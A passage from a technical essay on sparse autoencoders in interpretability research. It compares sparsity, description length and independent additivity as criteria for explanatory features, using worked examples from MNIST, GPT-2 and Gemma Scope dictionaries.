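where k measures the complexity of E. If k is the length of E in bits and the logarithm has base 2, this is the total length of the two-part code with its sign reversed. A hard-to-vary explanation is then one that no small edit can make shorter overall. Ayonrinde and Jaburi doubt that SAEs meet this standard, because some active atoms have little effect on the network's output and their coefficients are in effect free parameters. Those atoms may still shorten the description of the activation by making its reconstruction more accurate. They are idle only if the thing to be explained is what the network does, so brevity gives no verdict until someone has decided what the explanation is about.

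### Features that people can read separately

Ayonrinde and colleagues define an explanation of a phenomenon as a statement that gives some information about the phenomenon to anyone who knows the statement. A statement of any length can meet this definition. They use description length to choose between explanations when all else is equal. They say that a compressed description is not enough for their purpose, because people also have to be able to interpret it, so they add a second requirement, independent additivity.

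Split a code z into parts z₁, z₂ and so on, each of which keeps one active atom's coefficient and sets all the others to zero. An explanation e is independently additive if

e(z) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

In other words, someone who understands each feature separately also understands them together. The meaning of the plus sign depends on the form of the explanation. It is ordinary vector addition for activations and roughly stringing words together for verbal explanations, so that "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" give "the big blue bouncy ball". The property also helps with experiments, since a researcher who strengthens one feature can predict the effect without checking the others.

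The argument for this requirement is that if the meaning of each feature depended on which others were active, a reader would have to learn every combination of features, far more than anyone can hold in working memory. D features form on the order of D² pairs, and the number of larger sets grows much faster. In the GPT-2 dictionary, 25,000 atoms form about 312 million pairs, and the number of possible sets of up to 65 atoms has 195 digits.

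This is a good argument for wanting features that do not interact, but it is not yet an argument for sparse codes. Taken literally, it favors the raw activation, whose 768 neurons form only 294,528 pairs, about a thousandth as many as the atoms do.

The comparison changes if we count only pairs that are active on the same token. Then 65 active atoms form 2,080 pairs, while the neurons still form almost 300,000, because nearly all of them are active on every token. But if the features are additive, the reader can ignore pairs altogether. If they are not, 2,080 interactions are still far too many to follow, and only a code with a handful of active atoms would make the number manageable (5 atoms form 10 pairs).

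### Additivity without sparsity

Any linear decoder satisfies independent additivity in the vector sense, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge. Multiplying a dictionary matrix by a sum of codes gives the sum of the separate products, whether the codes have 65 nonzero entries or 25,000. The raw activation also satisfies it, because its "dictionary" has one atom per neuron and the activation is the sum of each neuron's contribution.

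Ayonrinde and colleagues rely on this when they compare bit counts, and describe the raw GPT-2 activation as a dense representation that still satisfies independent additivity. But one section earlier, they use dense neural activations as their example of features so causally entangled that nobody can interpret them. Both statements can be true only if additivity means one thing for vectors and another for meanings. A polysemantic neuron always contributes the same direction to the activation, but a reader who sees that the neuron is active can't tell which of its several concepts is present without looking at other neurons.

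Interpretability requires additive meanings, and a linear decoder does not guarantee them, since an SAE atom can be polysemantic even though the SAE's decoder is linear. Additive meanings also do not require sparsity. A weather station might report temperature, air pressure, humidity and wind speed. All four numbers are typically nonzero, so the report is dense, but it is readable because each number makes sense without the others.

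Additivity can make a description longer. Ayonrinde and colleagues infer from it that the length of a code is the sum of the lengths for its separate features. Suppose two atoms are each active on half of all tokens, and always on the same ones. Reporting them separately takes 2 bits per token, although 1 bit would cover both. In general, the sum of the separate entropies is never smaller than the entropy of the whole code, and it is larger whenever the atoms' activities are statistically dependent. Anyone who defines explanation as requiring both separate readability and the shortest possible description would have to decide which requirement takes priority when they conflict.

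### How many items a person can read

The weather report is easy to read because it has only four entries. With 700, it would be unreadable even if each entry were clear. The argument from additivity to sparsity must therefore also assume that a person can take in only a limited number of items for each activation. Ayonrinde and colleagues mention working memory when they count combinations of features, but they set no limit on the number of features active at once.

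A strict working-memory limit would rule out the paper's own example, because nobody can hold the GPT-2 SAE's 65 labels in working memory. Additivity allows people to read the labels one after another instead, but they could read 768 clear labels the same way in about twelve times as long. Sparse and dense descriptions would then differ only in the effort they take to read, and sparsity would not determine whether a description counts as an explanation.

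Another reply is that people need only read the strongest few atoms, which assumes that weakly active atoms seldom matter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the Monotonic Importance Heuristic and say that anyone who chooses a TopK SAE is already committed to it. The same assumption would also justify cutting a dense code short if its coefficients fall off quickly enough.

A reader might also take in several atoms as one unit. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow for dictionaries arranged in trees, where an atom can be active only if its parent is. They treat each tree as a single multidimensional feature that can be read independently, and include groups of atoms that are all active together. A limit on what people can read would then apply to the number of groups, and L0 could be much higher.

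Finally, people can extend their working memory with a notebook or a computer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people with enough time, concise explanations, memory devices and other cognitive tools could understand everything important about the behaviour of a broad class of intelligent systems. They call this the strong principle of explanatory optimism and leave it for others to prove or refute. If such aids are allowed, the number of items a person can manage depends on her tools, so an activation could gain an explanation because someone wrote better software.

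The working-memory argument does give researchers a reason to present few units at a time. But the right number depends on the reader, and what counts as a unit depends on what she can grasp as a whole, so neither is a property of the code.

### Brevity after faithfulness

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, including Ayonrinde, 2026) gives description length a more precise role. In this framework, a researcher divides a network into components joined by wires and explains each component. These explanations must combine, along the same wiring, into an explanation of what the whole network does. The best explanation is the least complex one that meets this requirement and is accurate enough.

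Gauderis and colleagues begin with the two-part code, treating the explanation as the model and the network's exact behaviour as the data. Statisticians usually minimize the combined length of the two parts because they have only noisy data and don't know what produced them. Interpretability researchers have access to the whole network, so Gauderis and colleagues separate the two parts and look for the least complex explanation within an error tolerance that the user chooses.

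Their worked example is a small linear classifier that takes 64 inputs and identifies two kinds of animal and two colours. They count 8 bits for each parameter and 16 bits for each component or wire. Describing the classifier as a single matrix takes 2,096 bits. Describing it by its original wiring, in which a bottleneck of four numbers feeds both an animal part and a colour part, takes 1,824 bits. The colour part does not need the bottleneck, and removing that connection reduces the total to 1,744 bits.

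An even shorter description, totalling 1,136 bits, merges the bottleneck and the animal part into one matrix with 64 parameters instead of 136. Because everything is linear, the merge does not change any output, but it leaves out a step that the network performs. If an explanation only had to match the outputs, this description would be preferred for its brevity. Gauderis and colleagues guard against such results by asking for an explanation detailed enough to reconstruct each component it covers.

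Faithfulness thus determines what counts as an explanation of this network, and brevity only ranks the candidates. Gauderis and colleagues make a similar point when they write that compositionality defines the space of valid explanations without distinguishing good ones from bad. Brevity is part of their definition of the best explanation, but they set a limit only on error, so a long, faithful explanation is still an explanation. For brevity to be part of what an explanation is, their framework would also need a maximum length.

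Sparse activations are not part of the definition either. Gauderis and colleagues do use a theorem about what they call compositional sparsity, the property that a function can be built from a manageable number of pieces, each depending on only a few variables. This is sparsity in how the pieces are connected, so every piece may still be active on every input.

The preference for sparse codes depends on the choice of coding scheme. Gauderis and colleagues divide complexity into the length of the network's description and the difficulty of relating its parts to human concepts, and warn that shortening the description can increase that difficulty. Experiments must determine whether short descriptions are in fact readable. The paper's formal solution is to choose a scheme that gives shorter strings to representations that people are likely to find easier to interpret, such as sparse, low-dimensional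 and hierarchical ones. Sparse codes are then short partly because the researcher expected them to be readable and chose the scheme accordingly. A researcher who expected people to do better with a few dense dimensions could give those the short strings, and they would then count as simpler under the same framework.

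## The view that description length should replace sparsity as the aim

If sparse codes are good because they are short, a researcher could measure their length directly and accept a denser code when it takes fewer bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues take this position. They treat sparsity as a proxy for description length that is usually but not always accurate, and they call an SAE chosen for its short description an MDL-SAE.

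Ayonrinde and Jaburi say this change of aim solves three problems. It discourages unwanted splitting of atoms, gives a principled way to choose a dictionary's width, and singles out one explanation of an activation where sparsity allows several. These claims are supported by one small experiment and a few examples simple enough to check by hand.

### Earlier scores in bits

Ramírez and Sapiro chose the sparsity and dictionary size of image models by counting bits. They intended their method for cases where sparsity is a modelling device rather than a hypothesis about the signals. They had published a shorter version in *Sparse coding and dictionary learning based on the MDL principle* (2010).

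Their algorithm starts each image patch with an empty code. It tries changing each coefficient in turn, keeps the one change that shortens the total description most, and repeats until no change shortens it. The total includes the residual, so a new atom has to remove more bits from the residual than it adds to the code. The researcher never sets L0, which can differ from patch to patch.

Description length also determines the size of the dictionary. One version of the method starts with a large dictionary and prunes the least used atoms, and another starts with none and adds them one at a time. Both stop when the description no longer gets shorter. On a standard test image of boats, pruning left 170 atoms and a description of 5.13 bits per pixel, compared with 8 bits for the raw image. Adding atoms stopped at 34 atoms and 5.19 bits, and a faster variant stopped at 20 atoms and 5.22 bits.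 The largest dictionary is more than eight times the size of the smallest, but the descriptions differ by less than 2%. Description length favours the 170 atoms, but by too little to safely conclude that the image has 170 parts rather than 20.

Ramírez and Sapiro tested their dictionaries on tasks such as removing noise from images, and the dictionaries did about as well as a method with carefully tuned settings. They did not ask whether people could understand the atoms.

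"Features as the Simplest Factorization", a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, brought the idea to neural activations. Researchers had no satisfying definition of a feature and no way to tell how many atoms a dictionary should have. To address both problems, the note suggests defining features as the atoms of whichever dictionary gives the simplest description of the activations, counting both the codes and the dictionary. To measure simplicity, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic made a 100-bin histogram of the entries in each matrix, one for the codes and one for the dictionary, and added up −log₂ p over all the entries.

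Anthropic tested this on artificial data with a known answer. They generated sparse vectors, projected them at random into 32 dimensions, and trained dictionaries of various sizes on the result. The best trade-offs between error and total information came from dictionaries with exactly as many atoms as there were true factors. On a plot, the curve "bounces" at that size. Anthropic thought similar bounces in real data would be significant evidence that there are real features to find. However, they asked readers to treat the result like something a colleague mentions at a lab meeting.

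Ayonrinde and colleagues make the weaker claim that features make up explanations and that simpler explanations are preferable, but they do not define features as the simplest factorization. They also measure length with a separate probability distribution for each atom instead of one histogram for all the codes, so their score accounts for some atoms being much more common than others.

### Choosing an SAE by its description length

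The selection procedure has five steps:

1. Set a tolerance for the reconstruction error or for the language model's prediction loss.
2. Train a set of SAEs with different widths and levels of sparsity, all within the tolerance.
3. Round the coefficients as coarsely as the tolerance allows.
4. Estimate how often each atom's rounded coefficient takes each value, including zero, and add up the atoms' entropies.
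5. Choose the SAE with the smallest total.

A reader of the forum version asked whether one SAE might give the shorter description when the error tolerance in the first step is loose, and another when it is strict. Ayonrinde and colleagues replied that they would expect this at a constant bit rate but had not tested it rigorously. If this does happen, the best dictionary for a layer depends on how much error is allowed.

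In this procedure, description length also replaces sparsity only in part. The second step still trains every SAE with an ordinary sparsity constraint, and uses description length only to choose among the results. It can't select a dictionary that gives short descriptions without being sparse if no one has trained it. Ayonrinde and colleagues list the compute needed to train many SAEs as a limitation, and suggest adding the entropy to the training loss in future work.

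*On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* partly adopts this aim. Its training loss includes a term for the size of the dictionary, and the paper derives the weights of the penalties from the data. In a test, the derived weights were within 2% of the best ones found by a search. But the penalties only approximate a number of bits. Others have used description length to compare finished dictionaries, as Ayonrinde and colleagues did. Fel and colleagues, for example, scored dictionaries of grouped atoms this way.

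### Strokes, fragments and whole digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the procedure on MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. The SAEs decomposed the pictures themselves, not a network's activations. They were BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest coefficients across a whole batch of inputs, so L0 is fixed on average but can vary from one picture to the next.

All the SAEs in the comparison had a squared error of 0.0150 on test pictures. Rounding the nonzero coefficients to about 5 bits each changed the error by about 0.0001. With the error held equal, a lower L0 required a wider dictionary.

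The narrowest dictionaries had many active atoms per picture. Most of the bits encoded coefficients, so the description grew in proportion to L0. The atoms were small fragments that could belong to almost any digit, and at the densest settings they began to look like principal components. The widest dictionaries had very few active atoms per picture, but identifying them took so many bits that the description was long again. Their atoms looked like whole digits from the dataset, somewhat blurred by noise because training had to stop early to prevent overfitting.

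The shortest description lay between these two, whereas minimizing L0 alone would have selected the whole digits. Its atoms were longer line segments, like pen strokes, and the same stroke could appear in several digits. A person asked to describe how a 7 differs from a 1 would probably mention strokes too.

This is encouraging, but it is a single result on simple data. Ayonrinde and colleagues judged a sample of the atoms themselves and did not collect ratings from other people. There is also no known correct number of strokes, so the minimum can't be checked the way Anthropic checked its bounces. A minimum can appear even without a true set of features, if widening the dictionary lowers L0 by less and less while the labels keep getting longer.

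The score also leaves out the bits needed to describe the dictionary, which may matter for MNIST. MNIST has 60,000 training pictures of 784 pixels each. At ½ log₂ N bits per number, the rule Ramírez and Sapiro use, one atom takes about 6,200 bits, or 0.1 bits per picture. A thousand atoms therefore add about 100 bits per picture, as much as seven active atoms at 5 bits for each coefficient and 10 for each label. Counting the dictionary would move the minimum towards narrower dictionaries, and it is unclear whether their atoms would still be strokes.

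Ayonrinde and colleagues also noticed that the description started to get longer at about the width where the number of dead atoms, those that are never active, started to rise. They did not study this systematically. If the pattern holds elsewhere, counting dead atoms would be an easy way to find roughly the right width without computing any entropies.

### Splitting one feature into several atoms

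As dictionaries grow, narrower atoms tend to replace broad ones, an effect known as feature splitting. Some splitting is useful. Ayonrinde and colleagues mention an early study in which a small SAE had one atom for mathematical terminology, while larger ones had separate atoms for topics such as quantifiers and category theory. The study also found dozens of atoms for the letter P in different contexts, which used up dictionary space without explaining much.

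Their model of unwanted splitting has two features, A and B, each either present or absent. One dictionary has an atom for each, v_A and v_B, and represents both together as v_A + v_B. A second dictionary has three atoms: v_A for A without B, v_B for B without A, and the sum v_A + v_B for both. No two of these are ever active at once. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation equally well, but the second always has a lower L0.

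Suppose features A and B are independent and each is present on 10% of tokens. Let H(p) be the entropy, in bits, of a report on whether an atom with probability p is active. The two-atom dictionary, with one atom per feature, takes 2H(0.1) = 0.938 bits per token. The three exclusive atoms, for A alone, B alone and both together, have probabilities 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, so they take 2H(0.09) + H(0.01) = 0.954 bits. The three atoms are sparser, with an L0 of 0.19 instead of 0.20, but their description is longer.

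The result changes if A and B usually occur together. If both are present on 8% of tokens and each occurs alone on only 2%, the three atoms take 0.685 bits, so the split dictionary is sparser and also gives a shorter description. With features this common, the split dictionary starts to give the shorter description when A and B occur together on about 2.5% of tokens, a correlation of about 0.16.

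| Tokens with both A and B | L0, two atoms | L0, three atoms | Bits, two atoms | Bits, three atoms | Bits, joint code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.938 |
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 | 0.680 |

The last column is for a sender who reports on all the atoms at once instead of one at a time. An activation has four possible states: neither feature, A alone, B alone, or both. Each state matches exactly one code in either dictionary, so a joint code takes the same number of bits with both dictionaries. If the sender also has to transmit the dictionary, splitting makes the total longer because it adds a third atom, however strong the correlation.

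The joint code is equally long for both dictionaries, so the preference for one over the other comes from coding the atoms separately. The three exclusive atoms are statistically dependent because the presence of one rules out the others, and coding them separately adds 0.016 bits in the first row and 0.005 in the second. For the two-atom dictionary, separate coding adds nothing if A and B are independent, but 0.258 bits if they usually occur together. Choosing the shorter separate code therefore means choosing the atoms that are closest to independent.

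Finding atoms that occur independently may well be a good aim, because they are easier to study one at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues justify separate coding by requiring that people be able to understand each feature on its own. But independence is a different aim from brevity. Someone who cared only about bits would use the joint code and have no reason to prefer either set of codes.

The example also depends on features being either on or off. Suppose each active atom also needs a 7-bit coefficient, and A and B always have the same strength when they occur together. The two-atom dictionary then takes 0.938 + 7 × 0.20 = 2.34 bits, and the three-atom dictionary takes 0.954 + 7 × 0.19 = 2.28. Splitting now gives the shorter description even though A and B occur independently, because it uses one coefficient instead of two when they occur together. If their strengths vary separately, the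 split dictionary would be less accurate than the two-atom one, because a single atom for the sum can't reproduce both strengths.

The letter P is an easier case if the atoms all point in the same direction. Suppose P appears on 1% of tokens, and a dictionary has ten atoms for it, one for each of ten equally common contexts. L0 is 0.01 with one atom or ten, so the two dictionaries are equally sparse. One atom takes 0.081 bits per token, and ten take 0.114. The additional 0.033 bits encode the context, but the receiver can rebuild the activation without it. A joint code has to encode the context too, so in this case splitting makes the description longer under either scheme.

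### Atoms that mix features

Description length can favour an atom that mixes two concepts over one that stands for a single concept. In the 8% case, suppose the dictionary has room for only one atom, and that v_A and v_B are perpendicular and have length one. An atom for A alone is active on 10% of tokens and takes 0.469 bits. It misses every occurrence of B, so the average squared error is 0.1. An atom for v_A + v_B that is active only when both are present is active on 8% of tokens, takes 0.402 bits and leaves an error of 0.04. The mixed atom is therefore sparser, takes fewer bits and leaves less error, but it does not show when A or B occurs alone.

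Mencattini and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind for idealised SAEs whose true concepts are perpendicular. If the most accurate SAE at a given L0 mixes concepts, any SAE that separates them and is at least as accurate must have more active atoms. The benefit of mixing depends on how often the concepts occur together. Mencattini and colleagues measure polysemanticity by how far each atom is from its nearest concept. An atom that matches one concept scores 0, and the atom v_A + v_B scores ½. Ayonrinde and colleagues would accept the same atom as worthwhile splitting when A and B are strongly correlated.

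Mencattini and colleagues count active atoms rather than bits, but the one-atom example shows that switching to bits would not necessarily help. They conclude that polysemanticity has to be considered separately, alongside length and error.

*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) also argues against pushing L0 as low as possible, but its argument doesn't rely on description length. An SAE mixes correlated features if its L0 is too low, and it mixes features in other ways if its L0 is too high. The paper gives a method for finding the right L0 for a given set of training data. The method recovers the true L0 in toy models. In language models, the L0 it gives coincides with the best results on sparse probing, which tests how well a few atoms can predict a known property of the text. The paper finds that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. These results support the complaint that sparsity is a poor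 thing to minimize, but they leave open whether description length should replace it, since one could instead keep L0 and aim for the correct value.

### Animals and birds

In the second toy example of Ayonrinde and colleagues, a feature for "bird" is never present without one for "animal", because every bird is an animal. Suppose that 20% of tokens concern animals and 5% concern birds. An ordinary SAE can use one atom for birds and another for all other animals, so the two atoms are never active together. L0 is then 0.20, and the description takes H(0.15) + H(0.05) = 0.896 bits.

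The alternative is a hierarchical code. The sender first reports whether there is an animal, and only if there is one does she report whether it is a bird. A quarter of the animals are birds, so this takes

H(0.2) + 0.2 × H(0.25) = 0.722 + 0.162 = 0.884 bits.

The hierarchical code is shorter but less sparse, because two atoms are active for every bird. Its L0 is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. (Ayonrinde and colleagues print a formula that adds the probability that an animal is a bird, 0.25, instead of the probability of a bird, 0.05. That would give 0.45, but the code is less sparse either way.) A researcher who minimized L0 would never choose the hierarchy, even though "animal" is a more natural concept than "animal that is not a bird".

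The saving is only 0.012 bits, or a little over 1%. As in the splitting example, it comes from the coding scheme and not from the atoms. A joint code for the three possible states (no animal, a bird, or another animal) takes 0.884 bits with either pair of atoms. This is the same as the hierarchical code, which is just the joint code written in two steps.

Without the hierarchical scheme, description length favours the same atoms as sparsity. A sender who reports on "animal" and "bird" separately needs H(0.2) + H(0.05) = 1.008 bits, more than she needs for the two exclusive atoms. Scoring ordinary SAEs by the sum of their atoms' entropies would therefore still favour "animal that is not a bird". Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that the hierarchical scheme saves bits only if the encoder and decoder have the same hierarchy built in. Their argument thus supports designing new kinds of SAE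 more than choosing differently among existing ones.

### Two codes for the same activation

The problem of uniqueness concerns a single activation and a dictionary that is already fixed. Ayonrinde argued in 2024 that sparsity and error together may fail to determine which code explains the activation. Suppose a dictionary contains the atoms f₁ and f₂, and also a third atom

f₃ = f₂ − αf₁,

where α is some number greater than −1. The activation x = f₁ + f₂ has an obvious code, with coefficient 1 on f₁ and 1 on f₂. But a second code has coefficient 1 + α on f₁ and 1 on f₃, and it gives

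(1 + α)f₁ + f₂ − αf₁ = f₁ + f₂.

Both codes have an L0 of 2 and rebuild x exactly. If f₂ and f₃ have different labels, the same activation has two different explanations, and the usual criteria give no reason to prefer either one.

Researchers use whichever code the encoder produces. Ayonrinde considers this arbitrary, because another encoder trained for the same dictionary might produce a different code. The encoder is only a convenient way for the sender to find a code.

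Ayonrinde also found an approximate case in Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. In a dictionary of about 16,000 atoms for layer 16, three atoms roughly satisfy the equation with α = 0.01. The automatic labels for the first pair of atoms are entirely about symbols, while the labels for the second pair also include expressions of inability. The search took a couple of minutes on a laptop, so a longer search might find clearer cases.

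With α this small, however, f₃ points in almost the same direction as f₂. To the extent that the equation holds, the dictionary contains two nearly identical atoms with very different labels. At least one label might be wrong, or the encoder might use the two atoms on different kinds of text. Either way, the conflict comes at least partly from the labelling, and a better rule for choosing codes would not remove it.

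Description length can break such ties because it depends on how common each coefficient is. Let α = 3, so that the second code needs a coefficient of 4 on f₁. Suppose that when f₁ is active, its coefficient is 1 a quarter of the time and 4 only one time in 64. Sending a 1 then takes 2 bits, and sending a 4 takes 6. If everything else is equal, the first code is 4 bits shorter, so it is the better explanation by this standard.

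But if f₃ is active 16 times as often as f₂, reporting f₃ takes about 4 bits fewer, and the two codes are again the same length. If f₃ is more common still, the second code is shorter. In the Gemma example, the two coefficients on f₁ differ by about 1% and would usually round to the same value. The choice between the codes would then depend almost entirely on whether f₂ or f₃ is more common.

The L1 norm would also break the tie. It is 2 for the first code and 2 + α for the second, so it favours the first whenever α is positive. Ayonrinde objects that nothing justifies choosing L1 over some other norm, and that L1 would be a third criterion on top of sparsity and error. Description length replaces sparsity, so there are still only two criteria.

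A harder problem is that, in the five-step procedure, the researcher estimates the probabilities from codes produced by the SAE's own encoder. If that encoder usually uses f₃ where it could have used f₂, then f₃ is common in the data, its label is short, and the code with f₃ has the shorter description. An encoder that usually used f₂ would make the other code shorter. The rule was supposed to avoid relying on an arbitrary encoder, but its result still partly depends on which encoder was used. To avoid this, the researcher would also have to search over the possible encoders and keep the one whose codes are shortest over the whole dataset. That would usually leave a single code for each activation, but the five-step procedure includes no such search.

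## The view that sparsity is a fact about what networks learn

A message with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a scheme that gives sparse codes short lengths assumes that each feature is usually inactive. On the third view, this assumption is an empirical claim about trained networks that could hold for some networks and not others.

On this view, researchers look for sparse codes because they expect the network's features to be rarely active. If they expected otherwise, they would look for dense codes. A short description still matters, but mainly as evidence that they have found the features the network uses.

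### Penalties as probabilities

The SAE's training objective follows from two assumptions about probability. Let D again be the dictionary matrix. Assume first that an activation equals Dz plus Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each entry. The negative log probability of x given z is then ‖x − Dz‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant. (With natural logarithms, one unit is about 1.44 bits.)

Assume next that each coefficient follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides:

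p(zᵢ) = (1/2b) e^(−|zᵢ|/b)

Its negative logarithm is |zᵢ|/b plus a constant. Adding up the coefficients, including the noise term, and multiplying everything by 2σ² gives

‖x − Dz‖² + (2σ²/b) ‖z‖₁.

This is the objective of an L1 SAE with λ = 2σ²/b. The code that minimizes it is both the most probable code for x and the shortest to describe. *Enhanced Signal Recovery via Sparsity Inducing Image Priors* (2018) relies on the same equivalence between a Laplace prior and L1 minimization. (A prior is a probability distribution assumed before seeing the data.) SAE coefficients are never negative, but an exponential prior leads to the same penalty.

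The L1 penalty corresponds to a Laplace prior, which assumes that coefficients are usually small, not that most of them are absent. A coefficient drawn from this prior is almost never exactly zero, and only about 10% of draws fall within b/10 of zero. The zeros in the best code come from the sharp corner of the penalty at zero.

A spike-and-slab prior is closer to the idea of an absent feature. Each feature is on with probability π and otherwise exactly zero (the spike). If it is on, its strength comes from a broad distribution (the slab), and takes B bits to send. For a dictionary of m atoms, a code then takes

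m × log₂(1/(1 − π)) + L0 × (B + log₂((1 − π)/π)) bits.

The first term is the number of bits needed to report every atom as off, which is the same for every code. The second is a penalty on L0 whose weight depends on π. In the GPT-2 example, π is 65/25,000, so switching an atom on adds 8.6 bits, not counting its coefficient. The 65 active atoms add 558 bits and the first term adds 94, for a total of 652 bits, the same as in the frequency-based scheme.

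| Probability that a feature is on (π) | Added bits for switching it on, without its coefficient |
| --- | --- |
| 0.26% (65/25,000) | 8.6 |
| 1% | 6.6 |
| 10% | 3.2 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 90% | −3.2 |

At π = 0.5, on and off are equally likely, so switching an atom off saves only the bits for its coefficient. Above 0.5, recording that an atom is off takes more bits than recording that it is on. A dense code can then be shorter, provided the coefficients don't need many bits.

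The slab also reflects an assumption about how strong active features are. *Bayesian l₀-regularized Least Squares* (2017) compares two common choices, Gaussian and Laplace. A narrow Gaussian slab shrinks large values too heavily, while a narrow Laplace slab behaves more like the L1 penalty. A researcher could also assume that groups of atoms switch on together, which would put the penalty on groups instead of single atoms.

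### When the assumption is wrong

Suppose the sender uses a scheme designed for π = 0.0026, but each feature is active on half of all tokens. Reporting whether one atom is on then takes 4.3 bits on average, whereas a scheme designed for π = 0.5 would take 1. The opposite mistake also wastes bits. If each feature is active on 0.26% of tokens, the scheme for π = 0.5 still takes 1 bit per atom, while the right scheme takes an average of 0.026.

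The sender can estimate π from the data instead of guessing it, and send it along with the dictionary, much as the sender in Ramírez and Sapiro's scheme transmits the number of active atoms for each image patch. If the estimated π is small, sparse codes are short because of something in the activations, and the researcher has learned a fact about the activations, or at least about the activations and her dictionary together.

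After comparing the GPT-2 SAE with the raw activations, Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest that the SAE compresses well because the true features that generate the data are sparse. They don't test this conjecture, but if it is right, the success of their own method depends on a contingent fact.

They also distinguish independent additivity, a property of the SAE's decoder, from the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that the network itself stores features as directions and adds them together. That hypothesis could be false whatever decoder a researcher uses.

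The contingent view is compatible with using description length to choose dictionaries, and it explains why that method so often selects sparse ones. The two views differ when a dense dictionary gives the shortest description. Someone who aims only for brevity would accept that dictionary as the best explanation. Someone looking for the network's own features would count it as evidence that those features are dense, but would want other evidence too, since a dictionary can compress well without containing them.

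### Why superposition needs rare features

Superposition gives a reason to expect sparse features in advance, because overlapping features interfere with one another when they are active together.

In the smallest case, a network stores two nonnegative features, f₁ and f₂, in one dimension as h = f₁ − f₂. A simple nonlinear decoder assigns a positive h to f₁ and the absolute value of a negative h to f₂, and sets the other feature to 0. If the features are 3 and 0, then h = 3 and the decoder recovers both. If they are 3 and 2, then h = 1 and the decoder wrongly returns 1 and 0.

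Suppose each feature is independently active with probability p, with strength uniform between 0 and 1. The decoder then leaves a fraction 2p/(4 − 3p) of each feature's variance unexplained. This is 0.5% if p is 1%, and 40% if p is 50%. If both features are always active, it is 200%, which is worse than always guessing the average. The best linear decoder leaves 50% unexplained however rare the features are. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the same limits for two features in one dimension. As the features become rarer, the nonlinear decoder's error approaches zero, while every linear decoder still leaves at least half the variance unexplained.

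In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) ask how many dimensions d a layer needs to store m features if at most k are active at a time and a decoder must be able to recover any such combination. Earlier results in compressed sensing imply that about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough with a suitable nonlinear decoder. For a linear decoder, Garg and colleagues prove that about k² log m are enough and that nearly as many are necessary.

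The k² comes from interference between active features. A linear probe for one feature returns that feature's value plus a contribution from every other active feature, equal to the other feature's strength times its overlap with the probe. To keep the total error below ε with k active features, each overlap must be below about ε/k. Random directions overlap this little once there are about k² log m dimensions, ignoring a factor that depends on ε.

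For a fixed k, the number of features a layer can store therefore grows exponentially with its width. But doubling k roughly doubles the width needed with the nonlinear decoder, and quadruples it with the linear one. If all m features can be active at once, at any strengths, no decoder can recover them from fewer than m dimensions.

If a network uses superposition and can still read its features back, the features must be sparse. This supports the contingent view, because the sparsity is then due to the network's limited width and not to what people find explanatory. However, the argument applies only to networks that use superposition. A network with fewer features than dimensions does not need sparse features, and researchers still dispute how much superposition real networks contain.

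### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, try to measure superposition with entropy. They train an SAE on a layer and add up each atom's coefficients over many inputs. Dividing by the total for all atoms gives each atom a share pᵢ. They then compute

F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

and call F the number of effective features. Four atoms with equal shares give F = 4. If one atom has 70% of the total and the other three have 10% each, F is only about 2.6. For a layer with N neurons, the ratio F/N measures superposition, and a value above 1 means that the layer has more effective features than neurons.

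This entropy measures how evenly a dictionary's total activity is spread across its atoms, and isn't the length of a code. F therefore doesn't show how many atoms are active together. If 100 atoms are active one at a time, equally often and at equal strength, F is 100. If all 100 are active at the same strength on every input, F is still 100, although the first code is as sparse as possible and the second is completely dense.

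Bereska and colleagues checked the measure on 100 toy networks that each compress 20 features into 5 neurons. The values they computed from SAEs correlated at 0.94 with reference values from the networks' weights.

In their experiment most relevant to the contingent view, Bereska and colleagues took small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences and forced each network's activations into fewer and fewer dimensions. For the reversal task, F/N rose from about 0.3 at the original 45 dimensions to about 1. Reducing the dimensions further made the network fail instead of pushing the ratio above 1. They think this is probably because these tasks need the same features on nearly every input, so there is no sparsity to make interference tolerable.

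If so, these trained networks have features that are not sparse, as the contingent view allows. But Bereska and colleagues did not vary feature sparsity while keeping everything else fixed, and they leave that test to future work.

Language models look different. For one 512-dimensional layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, Bereska and colleagues report 5,600 effective features in one place and 10,000 in another, or about 11 and 20 features per dimension. They recommend using such counts only to compare networks, because the result depends on the SAE. In one test, the count kept growing with dictionary size under a weak L1 penalty but levelled off under a stronger one. The measure also relies on an SAE trained to be sparse, so it can't independently show that the network's own features are sparse.

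### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, turn the contingent view into a mathematical theory with predictions. They postulate that a network's activations have the form

f(x) = Az(x),

where x is now the input text, f(x) is its activation, A is a matrix of M atoms of length one, and z(x) is a nonnegative code with at most K nonzero entries. Peng and colleagues call K the description length, although it counts atoms and not bits.

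They also require that, for some fixed γ > 0, A satisfies ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every vector v with at most 2K nonzero entries. The difference between two codes with K active atoms has at most 2K nonzero entries, so two different codes cannot produce the same activation. This rules out the earlier example, in which f₁ + f₂ had a second code using f₃, because those three atoms are linearly dependent. The theory therefore assumes that each activation has at most one such code, and the remaining question is whether the dictionary is unique.

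For that, Peng and colleagues need a condition called K-richness. Given any K atoms, the codes of the inputs that activate no other atoms must not all fit inside a finite number of smaller subspaces. Roughly, every combination of K atoms has to occur, and their strengths have to vary independently. If two atoms always had the same strength when they occurred together, their codes would lie on a single line and the condition would fail.

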